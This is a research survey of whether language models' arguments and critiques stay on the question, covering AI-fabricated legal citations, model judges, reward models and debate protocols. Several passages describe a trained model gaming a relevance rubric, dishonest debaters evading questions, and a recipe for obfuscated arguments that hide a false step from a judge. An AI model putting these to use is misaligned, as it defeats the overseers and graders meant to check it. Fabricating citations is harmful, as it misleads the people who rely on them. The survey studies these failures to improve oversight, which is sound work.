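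Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* records fabricated and misrepresented authorities separately. It lists ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which lawyers relied on ChatGPT. It lists four fabrications and five misrepresentations in *Coomer v. Lindell* (2025), and one fabrication and four misrepresentations in the British case *Munir* (2025). Misrepresentation can therefore be more common than fabrication in a filing, but three cases do not establish a rate.

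The published totals don't establish one either:

- *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026 alone. The total does not separate the types of error.
- In Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), Jukka Ruohonen analyses 719 incidents. Fabricated citations are the most common type and misrepresented precedents are also frequent, but Ruohonen gives no figures for either.
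- Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases and counted the parties, law firms and AI tools involved, not the types of error.
- Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. They also asked ChatGPT models to draft legal documents, and 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations were hallucinated. That rate covers only cases that do not exist or whose names do not match their references. It leaves out real cases cited for something they do not say.

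A count of the misrepresentations in Charlotin's database would probably be too low, because a judge has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument, whereas a quick search can expose an invented one. Automated checking cannot yet replace that reading. With search tools, GPT-5 found 83.2% of the misrepresentations in Liu and colleagues' test set, but its overall scores imply that only about 41% of the citations it flagged, for any type of error, were faulty.

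Even a complete count of misrepresentations would not measure how often filings miss the issue. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision for the principle that a plaintiff must prove the exact content of a defamatory statement. The decision contains no such principle, but the principle could still have been relevant to the dispute, and a different case might have supported it. A filing could also quote every case accurately and argue a point that nobody disputes, and none of these counts would include it.

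The clearest figure on citations that do not support their claims comes from Wikipedia. Wiki Education, which trains new editors, ran an AI detector on 3,078 articles and checked the 178 it flagged by hand. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that they cited real, relevant-sounding sources for information those sources did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. The detector can be wrong, and Wiki Education treats its results as a reason to check a text, not as proof of who wrote it (*Generative AI and Wikipedia*, 2026). Encyclopedia articles also have no disputed conclusion to defend, so the figure may not apply to arguments. No comparable count appears to exist for policy submissions.

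### Criticisms that would suit any paper

Peer reviews are closer to the critiques that the LMCA experts rated, since a reviewer looks for faults in a particular text. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports a search of model-written reviews of machine-learning papers for stock criticisms, such as requests for a more comprehensive analysis or for comparisons with more recent work. A Llama model used each phrase on between 9 and 37 of 50 papers, a Qwen model on between 2 and 24, and a GPT model on between 0 and 8. No phrase appeared in more than 14 of 192 human reviews.

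The journalists who labelled critical questions would have rejected such a general question as invalid. But a stock criticism can be right, and counting phrases cannot identify when it is. For example, a question about computing costs is a serious objection to a paper whose main claim is that its method is cheap.

Experts have judged newer models more favourably. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether it had enough evidence. On a composite of the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The models' correct criticisms were also more often significant, although the scientists complained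 that models exaggerated minor issues.

The comparison partly reflects the models' instructions. The researchers limited each model to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained 8.8 on average. A reviewer limited to five has good reason to leave out trivial ones. A similar limit might reduce digressions in other kinds of argument, but the study did not test the models without the limit.

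Both studies generated their model reviews for research, but *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) examines reviews submitted to journals and to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Two reviews of the same paper overlapped more in the problems they raised if a detector had flagged both as model-written. The difference at ICLR was 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. This overlap measures loss of variety rather than irrelevance, since two reviewers may make the same stock complaint or may both find the paper's fatal flaw.

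### Documented and asserted departures

| Departure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Moving to a recommendation sooner than people do | Documented in unprompted essays, as a matter of structure |
| Making criticisms that would suit almost any text | Documented for some models, and much rarer in the GPT model tested |
| Citing a real source that does not support the claim | Documented in court filings and Wikipedia articles, with no reliable rate for arguments |
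| Changing the subject | Documented on request, using labels that people have not checked |
| Answering a different question without being asked to | Individual examples, but no rate |
| Wandering further from the question as a text gets longer | Asserted, with no direct measurement |

The last two departures matter most to someone reading a three-thousand-word answer, but the evidence for them is the weakest. The LMCA dataset cannot show how often they occur, because its critiques are deliberately difficult. Drift over the turns of a debate is a different problem, because an opponent can object to it.

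Researchers could test both departures by combining existing methods. They would give people and models the same narrow questions, as Kim, Chang and colleagues did, and vary the word limit, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did, but extend it to several thousand words. Annotators would then mark which claim each passage supports. If models depart further from the question as they write more, the share of passages supporting some other claim should rise with the word limit. The human essays would show whether people also do this when they have to write that much.

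## Whether automated judges and reward models penalise irrelevance

Human annotators could go through a few hundred essays and mark which claim each passage supports, but training a language model takes many more scores than they could provide, so developers rely on model judges and reward models.

Good reward models nearly always detect when an answer belongs to a different question. It is much less clear whether they detect when a long, polished argument changes the question partway through, because nearly all the tests use short texts.

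### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how researchers trained a model judge on LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated critiques. Judges tested on LMCA normally write out their reasoning before giving a rating, and the researchers average several attempts because the ratings vary. This takes a lot of compute. It also makes training difficult, because experts would have to write example reasoning for every critique, and LMCA mostly contains ratings without reasoning.

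The researchers instead asked Qwen 3.6-27B to reply with a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or digit before producing one, so they could calculate an average rating in a single pass:

rating = Σ d × P(d), summed over the digits d from 0 to 9

If the model gives 7 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, its rating is 7.5. Rating in a single pass, without written reasoning, raised the untrained model's ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108.

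The training target for each critique was a Gaussian curve centred on the expert's rating. For a critique that an expert rated 5, the model had to put most of its probability on 5, some on 4 and 6, and almost none on 0 or 9. If the target had been only the average, the model could have met it by splitting its probability between 1 and 9. The model also received only a small penalty for near misses, which is sensible because the experts are uncertain.

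The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways. Training reduced the error on the test set in all five. It closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. The table covers those in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the weak critique | Number | Untrained judge's average rating | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
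|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The percentages correspond to about 17 model-written and 4 human-written critiques, so the difference between the two groups is based on few examples. The averages are at least as worrying, because the untrained judge rated worthless critiques of both kinds generously.

The untrained judge may have given higher scores to fluent, confident prose. Another possible explanation, which the researchers point out, is that model judges helped select LMCA's model-written critiques, so the weak ones tend to be those that judges overrate. The researchers consider this selection effect fairly small, because nobody chose critiques specifically to fool Qwen 3.6-27B.

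To check whether the judge had only learned the style of the training data, the researchers tested it on reworded critiques. The improvement persisted, and each critique's rating barely changed. This rules out memorised wording, but the judge could still be relying on other superficial cues that rewording doesn't remove. Results on Mandarin translations were less consistent, and in two of the five divisions the trained judge did worse than the untrained one. Too little training may be the cause. In one division, the researchers went through the training data twelve times instead of three, and the error fell to 0.053 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin, about half the untrained model's error in each language.

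These results all use the overall rating, so they do not show whether the trained judge recognises irrelevant critiques in particular. The researchers next plan to train other models to score well with such a judge, and they expect those models to exploit its weaknesses.

### Counterexamples that people reject

A larger model was also too generous in a different task. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models propose counterexamples to definitions of twenty concepts, such as "friend" and "to lie". Another model instance then repaired the definition, and the process repeated. A counterexample, however vivid, is useful only if the definition gets the case wrong.

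Five people (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) judged 60 of the counterexamples. They accepted 32% on average, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. Opus accepted about twice as many counterexamples overall, but not necessarily twice as many invalid ones. The published counts measure its leniency more directly. Of the five people's 300 judgements, 204 were rejections, and in 96 of those cases (47%) Opus had accepted the same counterexample.

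In one case, the counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people replied that this isn't a game. Opus accepted the counterexample, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists. In another case, a definition said that neighbours live close to each other, and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour was two miles away. Opus and the human raters rejected the counterexample because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

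The people often disagreed with one another too. The κ between pairs of them ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, and the κ between Opus and the majority verdict was 0.42. Opus therefore seems to have applied a lower threshold for acceptance while partly agreeing with the people about which counterexamples were better.

Raters in the study could reject a counterexample because the definition already handled it or because it was "unclear". The "unclear" label covered confusing scenarios, unrealistic ones and ones that did not engage with the definition, so the study does not measure leniency towards irrelevance separately from leniency towards other faults.

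Bad objections may also make a text longer. Over fifty rounds with a mixture of models, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, but their accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. By the end, Opus rated only 9% of the counterexamples as valid, down from 48%. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that the repairs may have addressed problems that did not exist. A writer who responds to every objection that a lenient judge accepts could similarly fill an argument with irrelevant qualifications.

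### Spotting red herrings

Research on fallacies gives a narrower test, because the red herring is a standard category. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) had models explain training examples and extract recurring patterns from them, then asked models to classify short statements and dialogues into thirteen types of fallacy. One pattern for red herrings was "You asked about X, but I will tell you about Y."

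Including the patterns in the prompt raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 61.7% to 72.2%, and adding similar examples with explanations raised it to 74.2%, the best result. But accuracy was about 22% lower, on average, for a group of five fallacies, including red herrings, that depend more on context than on logical form. Every text in the main dataset contained a fallacy, so the results do not show how often a model would wrongly label a sound argument a red herring.

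Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025), in *Iffy-Or-Not*, built a browser extension that highlights fallacies in online comments. They dropped two of their original seven fallacies, red herrings and hasty generalisations, because their model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, did badly on both. They give no figures for these two. The model's accuracy was 85% across the other five fallacies and statements with no fallacy. Much stronger models are now available, so the decision is better evidence about that small model than about what a judge can do today.

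People also find red herrings difficult to identify. Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, report that two experts marked twenty types of fallacy in 1,440 Italian social media posts, discussing their disagreements after each of five rounds. Their final agreement was 0.54 over all types but only 0.44 for red herrings. Recognising a red herring requires knowing what the issue is, which often isn't stated in a short post. A judge given the official's exact question with the answer has an easier task.

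A model may also resist a red herring without detecting it. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. They kept only the cases in which the model answered correctly and did not change its answer when given a false claim with no supporting argument. They then presented up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer and repeated the question after each one.

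Across four sets of questions, DeepSeek-V3 avoided switching to the wrong answer in an average of 94.5% of red-herring cases, and the largest Llama 3.1 model in 89.1%. The Llama model did much worse against straw men (57.1%) and against equivocation, which exploits a shift in the meaning of a word (29.4%). Shen and colleagues conclude that fallacies of distraction and distortion are especially effective, but red herrings are an exception within that group.

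This is probably because a red herring gives a model little reason to change an answer it already has. Resisting a red herring is a different skill from penalising an essay that contains one. The test also counts an expression of uncertainty as resistance, so it would not detect a drop in confidence like the one that irrelevant evidence caused in GPT-4o.

### How a reward model can neglect the question

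A reward model has less opportunity than a judge to explain what it is grading, since it usually produces only a number. Write this number as r(x, y), where x is the question and y is the answer. Each training pair contains a better answer (y⁺) and a worse one (y⁻) to the same question. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard training loss for one pair:

loss = log(1 + exp[r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)])

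The loss is 0.13 if the better answer scores two points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the better answer scores two points lower. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss.

Suppose a reward model is trained on pairs in which both answers address the question and people always prefer the clearer one. A score g(y) that measured only the clarity of the answer y would rank every pair correctly, and its loss would be close to zero if the gaps between scores were large enough. This data would therefore not train the model to check whether an answer fits the question.

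Pairs whose correct order depends on the question would remove this shortcut. Let F be a careful forecast of road deaths and R the constructed answer that recommends the congestion charge. F is better when the question is whether deaths will fall, and R is better when the question is whether the city should adopt the charge. If a score depends only on the answer, F leads R by the same amount, d, under both questions. The combined loss is

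log(1 + exp[−d]) + log(1 + exp[d])

This sum is smallest when d is zero, where it equals 1.39, or 0.69 per pair. A score that doesn't depend on the question therefore can't do better than chance on these two pairs, but one that does can reduce both losses almost to zero.

Real training data fall somewhere between these extremes. Reward models also usually start out as language models, which process the question and answer together. They are therefore unlikely to ignore the question completely, but finding out how much they use it requires a test.

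### Keeping the answer and changing the question

In a *question-swap test*, an evaluator scores the same answer twice, once with the question it answers and once with a different question. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | "Will the charge reduce road deaths within three years?" | "Should the city adopt the charge?" |
|---|---|---|
| F: careful forecast of deaths | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| R: recommendation to adopt the charge | 2.4 | 3.0 |

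The reward model scores R, the recommendation, 0.6 lower with the official's question than with the question R answers, so its scores depend partly on the question. But with the official's question, it still scores R 0.4 higher than F, the forecast. A model trained on these scores would learn to write recommendations when people ask for forecasts. The test should therefore check whether the better answer scores higher under each question, as well as whether the scores change.

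The size of the drop can also mislead. The training loss depends only on the difference between two answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score for that question doesn't change the loss. If the reward model added 1 to both scores in the middle column, R's drop of 0.6 would become a rise of 0.4. R's lead over F would still be 0.4 under the official's question and 1.8 under the other, so comparing leads is safer than comparing single scores.

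Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested real reward models by swapping the questions paired with rated chat responses from a public dataset. They scored each response with its own question, with four random questions, and with three related questions that a language model had written to ask for something else. They measured the average drop in score after a swap, in standard deviations of the reward model's original scores.

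| Reward model | Drop with random questions | Drop with related questions | Own question beat all four random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 99% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.60 | 2.55 | 98% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 99% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 2.16 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.08 | 88% |

A response's own question would rank first 20% of the time by chance, so all five models clearly distinguished answers that fit the question from answers that did not. For four of them, the drop was smaller when the wrong question was related to the right one. That case is harder and closer to replacing a forecast with a recommendation.

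The researchers also checked whether the original questions scored higher than the random ones whatever the answer. When they replaced the answer with a stock reply thanking the user for the question, the original question scored higher only about 20% of the time. The drops with random questions therefore come from the mismatch between question and answer. With related questions, however, two of the reward models, including the second in the table, favoured the original question more often than chance even with the stock reply, so part of their drop may have nothing to do with the answer.

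Ordinary accuracy tests would not detect differences in how strongly reward models react when the question is swapped for a random one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models from the same starting point, some on the pairwise loss and some to predict human ratings directly. Both kinds ranked about 75% of held-out pairs correctly. With random questions, scores fell by an average of about 2.0 standard deviations for the pairwise models and 2.8 for those trained on ratings.

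### Removing the question altogether

Instead of swapping the question, researchers can delete it and see whether the scores change. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried both with reward models for mathematics. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, the reward model chose one, and the researchers measured how often the chosen solution was correct, averaged over four sets of problems.

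| What the reward model received | Qwen maths model, best of 16 | Small Llama model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by a reward model | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Solutions with the right question | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solutions with no question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solutions with the wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Deleting the question made little difference, and Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is internally consistent. But in the Llama test, attaching the wrong question removed the entire benefit of using a reward model, so the reward model must have been using the question when one was present. It was often effective without the question, perhaps because a worked solution usually repeats enough of the problem to reconstruct it.

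Reconstructing the question is harmless in mathematics when the solution addresses the right problem. It is riskier with an argument like the constructed answer, which suggests a different question from the official's. These reward models were also trained to predict whether a solution was correct, unlike those that use the pairwise loss. The result supports using swaps rather than deletions, but it does not estimate how well reward models grade arguments.

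### Off-topic answers in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 includes a subset called *Focus*, which tests whether reward models and judges prefer answers to the question the user asked. To build it, Malik and colleagues had a language model slightly alter 495 real requests, so that responses to the altered versions would be off topic or unresponsive to the originals. Each item contains one normal response to the original request and three responses to altered versions. A reward model passes if it gives the normal response the highest score, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

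The method follows LLMBar, a 2024 test of model judges. LLMBar's "Neighbor" items paired a response to the given instruction with a response to a similar but different instruction, in an early attempt to test whether a judge would choose a good answer to the wrong question.

The Focus scores in the 2025 paper are high. The table also gives scores on the mathematics subset for comparison.

| Model | Type | Focus | Mathematics |
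|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 98.4% | 77.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 97.6% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 92.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 86.2% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 80.5% | 89.8% |

Small, specialised reward models did better on Focus than much larger general models acting as judges, even though one of those judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was far better at mathematics. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well it recognises unresponsive answers. All the judges in the table now have successors, which may have narrowed the gap.

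The best reward model scores above 98% on Focus, so the subset can no longer do much to separate the leading models. It covers general requests, such as writing tasks and ordinary questions, and a response to an altered request can be visibly wrong from the start. The constructed answer is harder to detect because it discusses the right charge in the right city, and some of its evidence would belong in a proper forecast. Malik and colleagues checked the method of generating the wrong responses by hand, but not every response, so a few may be acceptable answers.

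Developers may have little incentive to improve reward models' scores on the Focus subset of RewardBench 2. A reward model's average score across the benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with how much it helped when choosing among sixteen answers to questions from other benchmarks. Its Focus score was less closely related to those results because, as Malik and colleagues explain, the other benchmarks do not directly measure the same skill. A reward model could therefore get worse at recognising irrelevance without much change in its results on those benchmarks.

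### Measuring the credit for one passage

The question swaps and Focus items don't show how a reward model treats an irrelevant paragraph inside an otherwise useful answer of several thousand words. The chat responses, fallacy examples and counterexamples are mostly short. Mathematical solutions can have many steps, but they test calculation rather than argument. LMCA comes closest because some of its positions and critiques are long, but its judges give each critique only one overall score.

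An evaluator could extend the swap to single passages. The credit that a reward model gives to a passage p is the score of the whole answer minus the score of the answer without that passage:

credit(x, p) = r(x, y) − r(x, y without p)

Both scores use the same question, so any constant the model adds for that question cancels out. Suppose deleting paragraph C, about money for buses, lowers the constructed answer's score by 0.3 under the official's question and by 0.4 under the question of whether to adopt the charge. Since the paragraph doesn't help with the forecast, deleting it shouldn't lower the score under the official's question.

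Some of the 0.3 may be a reward for length. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that found a strong correlation between reward scores and text length. Comparing the paragraph's credit under both questions helps separate out this effect, since its length is the same in each case. Deleting a paragraph can also break the transitions around it, so the evaluator should repair them before scoring the shorter version. If a point is repeated, deleting one copy may barely change the score because the other remains, as also happens with probability-based measures.

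### Separating what the answer earns by itself

Some researchers have tried to build attention to the question into the training. Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reward decomposition for generalizable RLHF*, divide the score into two parts:

r(x, y) = prompt-free reward(y) + prompt-related reward(x, y)

The *prompt-free reward* depends on the answer alone, and the *prompt-related reward* depends on how the answer relates to the question. In the invented example, some of R's lead over F might come from better prose, which would raise its score by the same amount whatever the question. Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free reward to decide which training pairs to emphasise, so that the model learns less from pairs it could rank without the question.

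A large prompt-free reward can be appropriate, because clear writing improves an answer to almost any question. The reward becomes a problem when it outweighs the prompt-related part, as it would if R's polish made up for its failure to forecast anything.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) takes a related approach, representing the intention behind a prompt separately from its wording and using additional training data to strengthen that intention's effect on the score. This could help with the official's question, in which the outcome, the place and the deadline are all part of what the official wants to know. But the intention has to be specific enough to distinguish F from R, since "wants information about the congestion charge" would fit both.

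### Relevance as an item in a rubric

Developers can also reward relevance explicitly. In a *rubric-based reward*, a model judge marks an answer against a list of criteria, and a weighted sum of the marks becomes the reward. One criterion might be "The response addresses the user's question."

A judge can have an explicit, suitable criterion and still misapply it or misread the answer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) compares rubric-based judges on RewardBench 2, including the Focus subset, and sorts their failures by cause. Its categories include failures that did not come from the rubric.

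How a rubric weights and combines its marks also affects how much it penalises irrelevance. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to accuracy, clarity, organisation and relevance, and the constructed answer gets full marks for the first three and 0.2 for relevance. Its reward is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) / 4, or 0.80. A rougher forecast that gets 0.7 for each of the first three and 1 for relevance gets 0.78. If the relevance mark instead multiplies the average of the other three, the constructed answer falls to 0.20 and the forecast gets 0.70. LMCA's overall score starts from a similar product.

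Multiplying by the relevance score makes mistakes about relevance do more damage. The Llama judge in the Touché debates rejected about a quarter of the acceptable replies, and a judge with that error rate would ruin the scores of many good answers. Multiplying also increases the reward that the model being trained can gain by gaming the relevance item.

In principle, a model could easily game a general item. Besides adding "Yes" at the top, it could end every paragraph with "which is why deaths will fall", and a judge that checks for signs of an answer might then give full marks even though the evidence had not changed. How readily models learn to do this in training, and how often judges reward it, are open questions.

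More specific items leave less room for it:

- The response says whether road deaths in this city will fall within three years.
- It gives evidence about deaths, not only about traffic.
- It considers whether faster driving or extra motorcycles would cancel out the benefit.
- It gives a reason to expect the effect before the deadline.

Adding "Yes" satisfies only the first item. A model could still invent crash figures to satisfy the second, but that would be a false claim, which a fact-checker can look up. However, this method requires new items for every question. If a language model writes them, it should see only the question, or it may choose criteria that the answer already meets.

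A developer can test a relevance item before using it by having the judge mark the constructed answer twice, first against the official's question and then against the question of whether to adopt the charge. The second mark should be much higher. If the two marks are the same, the item is probably measuring topic or style, and giving it more weight will not help.

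## Relevance in debates between models

A model judge that grades a single argument has to notice irrelevant passages itself, whereas in a debate the opponent has a reason to point them out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models by having them debate each other. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then judges which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains what the other loses.

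Suppose one debater answers the official with the constructed argument for adopting the congestion charge. The opponent can reply that the traffic figures do not cover deaths and that a recommendation is not a forecast. A judge who had missed these problems would then see them, and a debater who kept losing this way should learn to argue about deaths.

The opponent will learn to expose irrelevance only if doing so wins more often than the alternatives. If a digression or a forceful accusation impresses the judge just as much, the opponent may learn to produce those instead. In experiments, opponents have both exposed real flaws and learned tricks of this kind.

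### Evasion by human debaters

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people played the debaters. One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a tricky physics question, and the other defended a wrong answer. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

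Debates in which the debaters could write whatever they liked did not work reliably, even with capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, then added a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections each side had answered.

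Dishonest debaters also shifted their claims. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which half of the sentence the opponent attacked.

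The researchers changed the rules in response. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the problems and the changes.

| Problem | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Evading questions | *Structured rounds*: each side states a few claims and objects to the other's. The next round is about one claim and one objection to it |
| True claims that mislead when taken together | *Meta-debate*: a debater can dispute whether the claims in a round support the answer |
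| Arguments over what counts as "true" | The debaters argue about which answer to a question is better |
| Shifting meanings | *Cross-examination*: a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent, which knows nothing of what happened later in the debate |
| Returning to the same question indefinitely | *Recursion payments*: choosing the subject of the next round costs part of a debater's score |
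| Exaggerated certainty | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for winning |
| An unclear original question | *Question-definer*: someone who has not seen the debate decides what the question means |

The meta-debate does the most to expose irrelevance, because it lets an opponent accept all the facts and argue that they don't support a forecast. An opponent who had to dispute one paragraph of the constructed answer would probably lose, since each factual claim is true. The question-definer also helps by defining the issue without being influenced by the arguments, much as a grader does by writing down T before reading an answer.

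The 2019 rules also allowed a debater to concede an objection, which then became part of the argument. This is a sensible way to keep a minor error from deciding the debate. For example, if the consultant says that traffic fell by 19% in the other city and the opponent proves that it fell by 18%, the consultant can accept the correction and continue.

Barnes and Christiano considered the new rules an improvement, but they do not report how much each one helped.

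### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even under the revised rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* and had no solution to it.

They give a recipe for making one. Suppose that a claim F is false and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater picks another claim, A, that has about a 50% chance of being true, and argues:

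1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, step 2 is false, and if A is false, step 1 is false. Exactly one step is wrong, but nobody knows which. The debater can then split each step into two in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps and only one is false, so a judge who checks one step at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

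Let F be "the charge will not reduce road deaths" and A be "most drivers who give up their cars will switch to motorcycles". Suppose both debaters know that F is false, but only from long experience with such forecasts, which they cannot pass on to the judge. F and A both bear directly on the official's question. Under Walton's test, a chain connects each of them to the issue, so objecting that either is irrelevant would not help.

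An honest debater who can't locate the mistake in a long argument can say only that there is probably one somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The two cases look much the same to the judge, because nearly every step that anyone checks is right.

An irrelevant argument is much easier to criticise than an obfuscated one, because the critic can point to the gap between what the argument supports and the claim at issue. It is therefore fair to require critics to identify a relevance failure, but requiring them to identify the flaw in an obfuscated argument would penalise honest critics.

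*Prover–estimator debate*, a protocol from 2025, is meant to remove the need to locate the error. One model, the prover, divides a problem into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The estimator can then express doubt about the argument as a whole without saying which claim is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that this avoids obfuscated arguments when a problem divides into sufficiently stable subproblems, which roughly means that small errors in the parts have little effect on the final answer.

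The official's question may not meet that condition. Suppose the charge would prevent 20 deaths among people in cars and cause 18 among motorcyclists. Total deaths would fall by two, but a debater who estimated 21 motorcyclist deaths would conclude that the total would rise. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposes a newer protocol, but this line of research is mathematical and does not test whether judges recognise irrelevant prose.

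### Drift in group discussions

Researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem and vote on the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debates before a judge. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) studied such discussions and found that long ones sometimes make answers worse, which they called *problem drift*.

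In the main experiments, three copies of Llama 3.1 70B took on different expert roles, such as a translator and a native speaker. They discussed each task for seven turns and voted on a solution after every turn. A program scored each solution from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a correct or reference answer. Becker and colleagues define a measure called FOCUS as the change in this score:

FOCUS in turn r = score after turn r − score after turn r − 1

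A discussion has problem drift if its FOCUS values over a series of turns add up to less than zero. It recovers if the score later returns to its earlier level or rises above it.

| Tasks | Drifted at some point | Ended worse than after the first turn | Recovered, as a share of those that drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three generative tasks (summarising, paraphrasing and translating) | 75–89% | 54–70% | 9–20% |
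| Six reasoning and knowledge tasks | 7–16% | 5–9% | 19–45% |
| One instruction-following task | 21% | 12% | 45% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different ranges of 76–89% for generative tasks and 7–21% for "high-complexity" tasks, which appear to include instruction following. Longer discussion also sometimes helped, with 4–38% of discussions, depending on the task, ending with a better answer than they had after the first turn.

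Eight annotators then examined excerpts from 170 drifting discussions and could give each excerpt several labels. The most common labels were lack of progress (35%), low-quality feedback (26%) and lack of clarity (25%). They applied "task non-compliance", which covers both going off topic and following instructions badly, to 35 excerpts (21%). They found none of the listed errors in 29 excerpts.

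Becker and colleagues also built a detector, DRIFTJudge, which compares the solutions from two consecutive turns. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it found 57% of the drifting cases, but only 15% of its alarms were correct, so acting on every alarm would mostly interrupt discussions that had not drifted.

Their remedy, DRIFTPolicy, adds a fourth agent that advises the others on how to improve the discussion. In the headline result, it prevented 31% of drift, which the paper's conclusion attributes to weaker agents. With Llama 3.1 70B on the same multiple-choice questions, DRIFTPolicy reduced the average number of drifting discussions from 49.0 to 39.7 (19%), while regenerating the bad turn reduced it to 35.7 (27%). In both cases the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to step in, so these figures do not include the detector's mistakes.

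A second attempt with no advice did better than advice, which is a little surprising. Some of the drift may have been chance variation in what the agents wrote, which a new attempt can fix without anyone diagnosing the problem.

### Whether a falling score means leaving the question

Despite the name "problem drift", FOCUS measures only whether the agents' answer gets worse, not whether they wander away from the problem. Their answer can get worse even when they discuss only the question.

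This is clearest in translation. In one of the paper's examples, the agents had to translate a German sentence. They agreed on "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending", but one later proposed replacing "statement" with "claim" and "arrogant" with "presumptuous". Every message was about the translation, but the program scores translations by their similarity to a reference, so a harmless change of wording can lower the score. Changes like these probably explain much of the high rates of drift on generative tasks.

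FOCUS can also miss a real departure from the question. If the agents agree on the right answer and then talk about something else for five turns, the score never falls. It also cannot fall in a discussion that begins with a completely wrong answer and never improves. On one set of expert science questions, half of the discussions had a poor score throughout, so they could not count as drifting, whatever the agents talked about.

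Becker and colleagues tried an alternative that compares the meaning of the agents' messages with the task description. It had almost no correlation with FOCUS (0.024). They preferred FOCUS, partly because a discussion can range widely and still reach the right answer. That is reasonable for people who care about the answer, but it means FOCUS measures performance. The alternative seems closer to measuring topical relevance, and the constructed answer would pass that test. Neither measures whether the agents' reasons bear on the issue.

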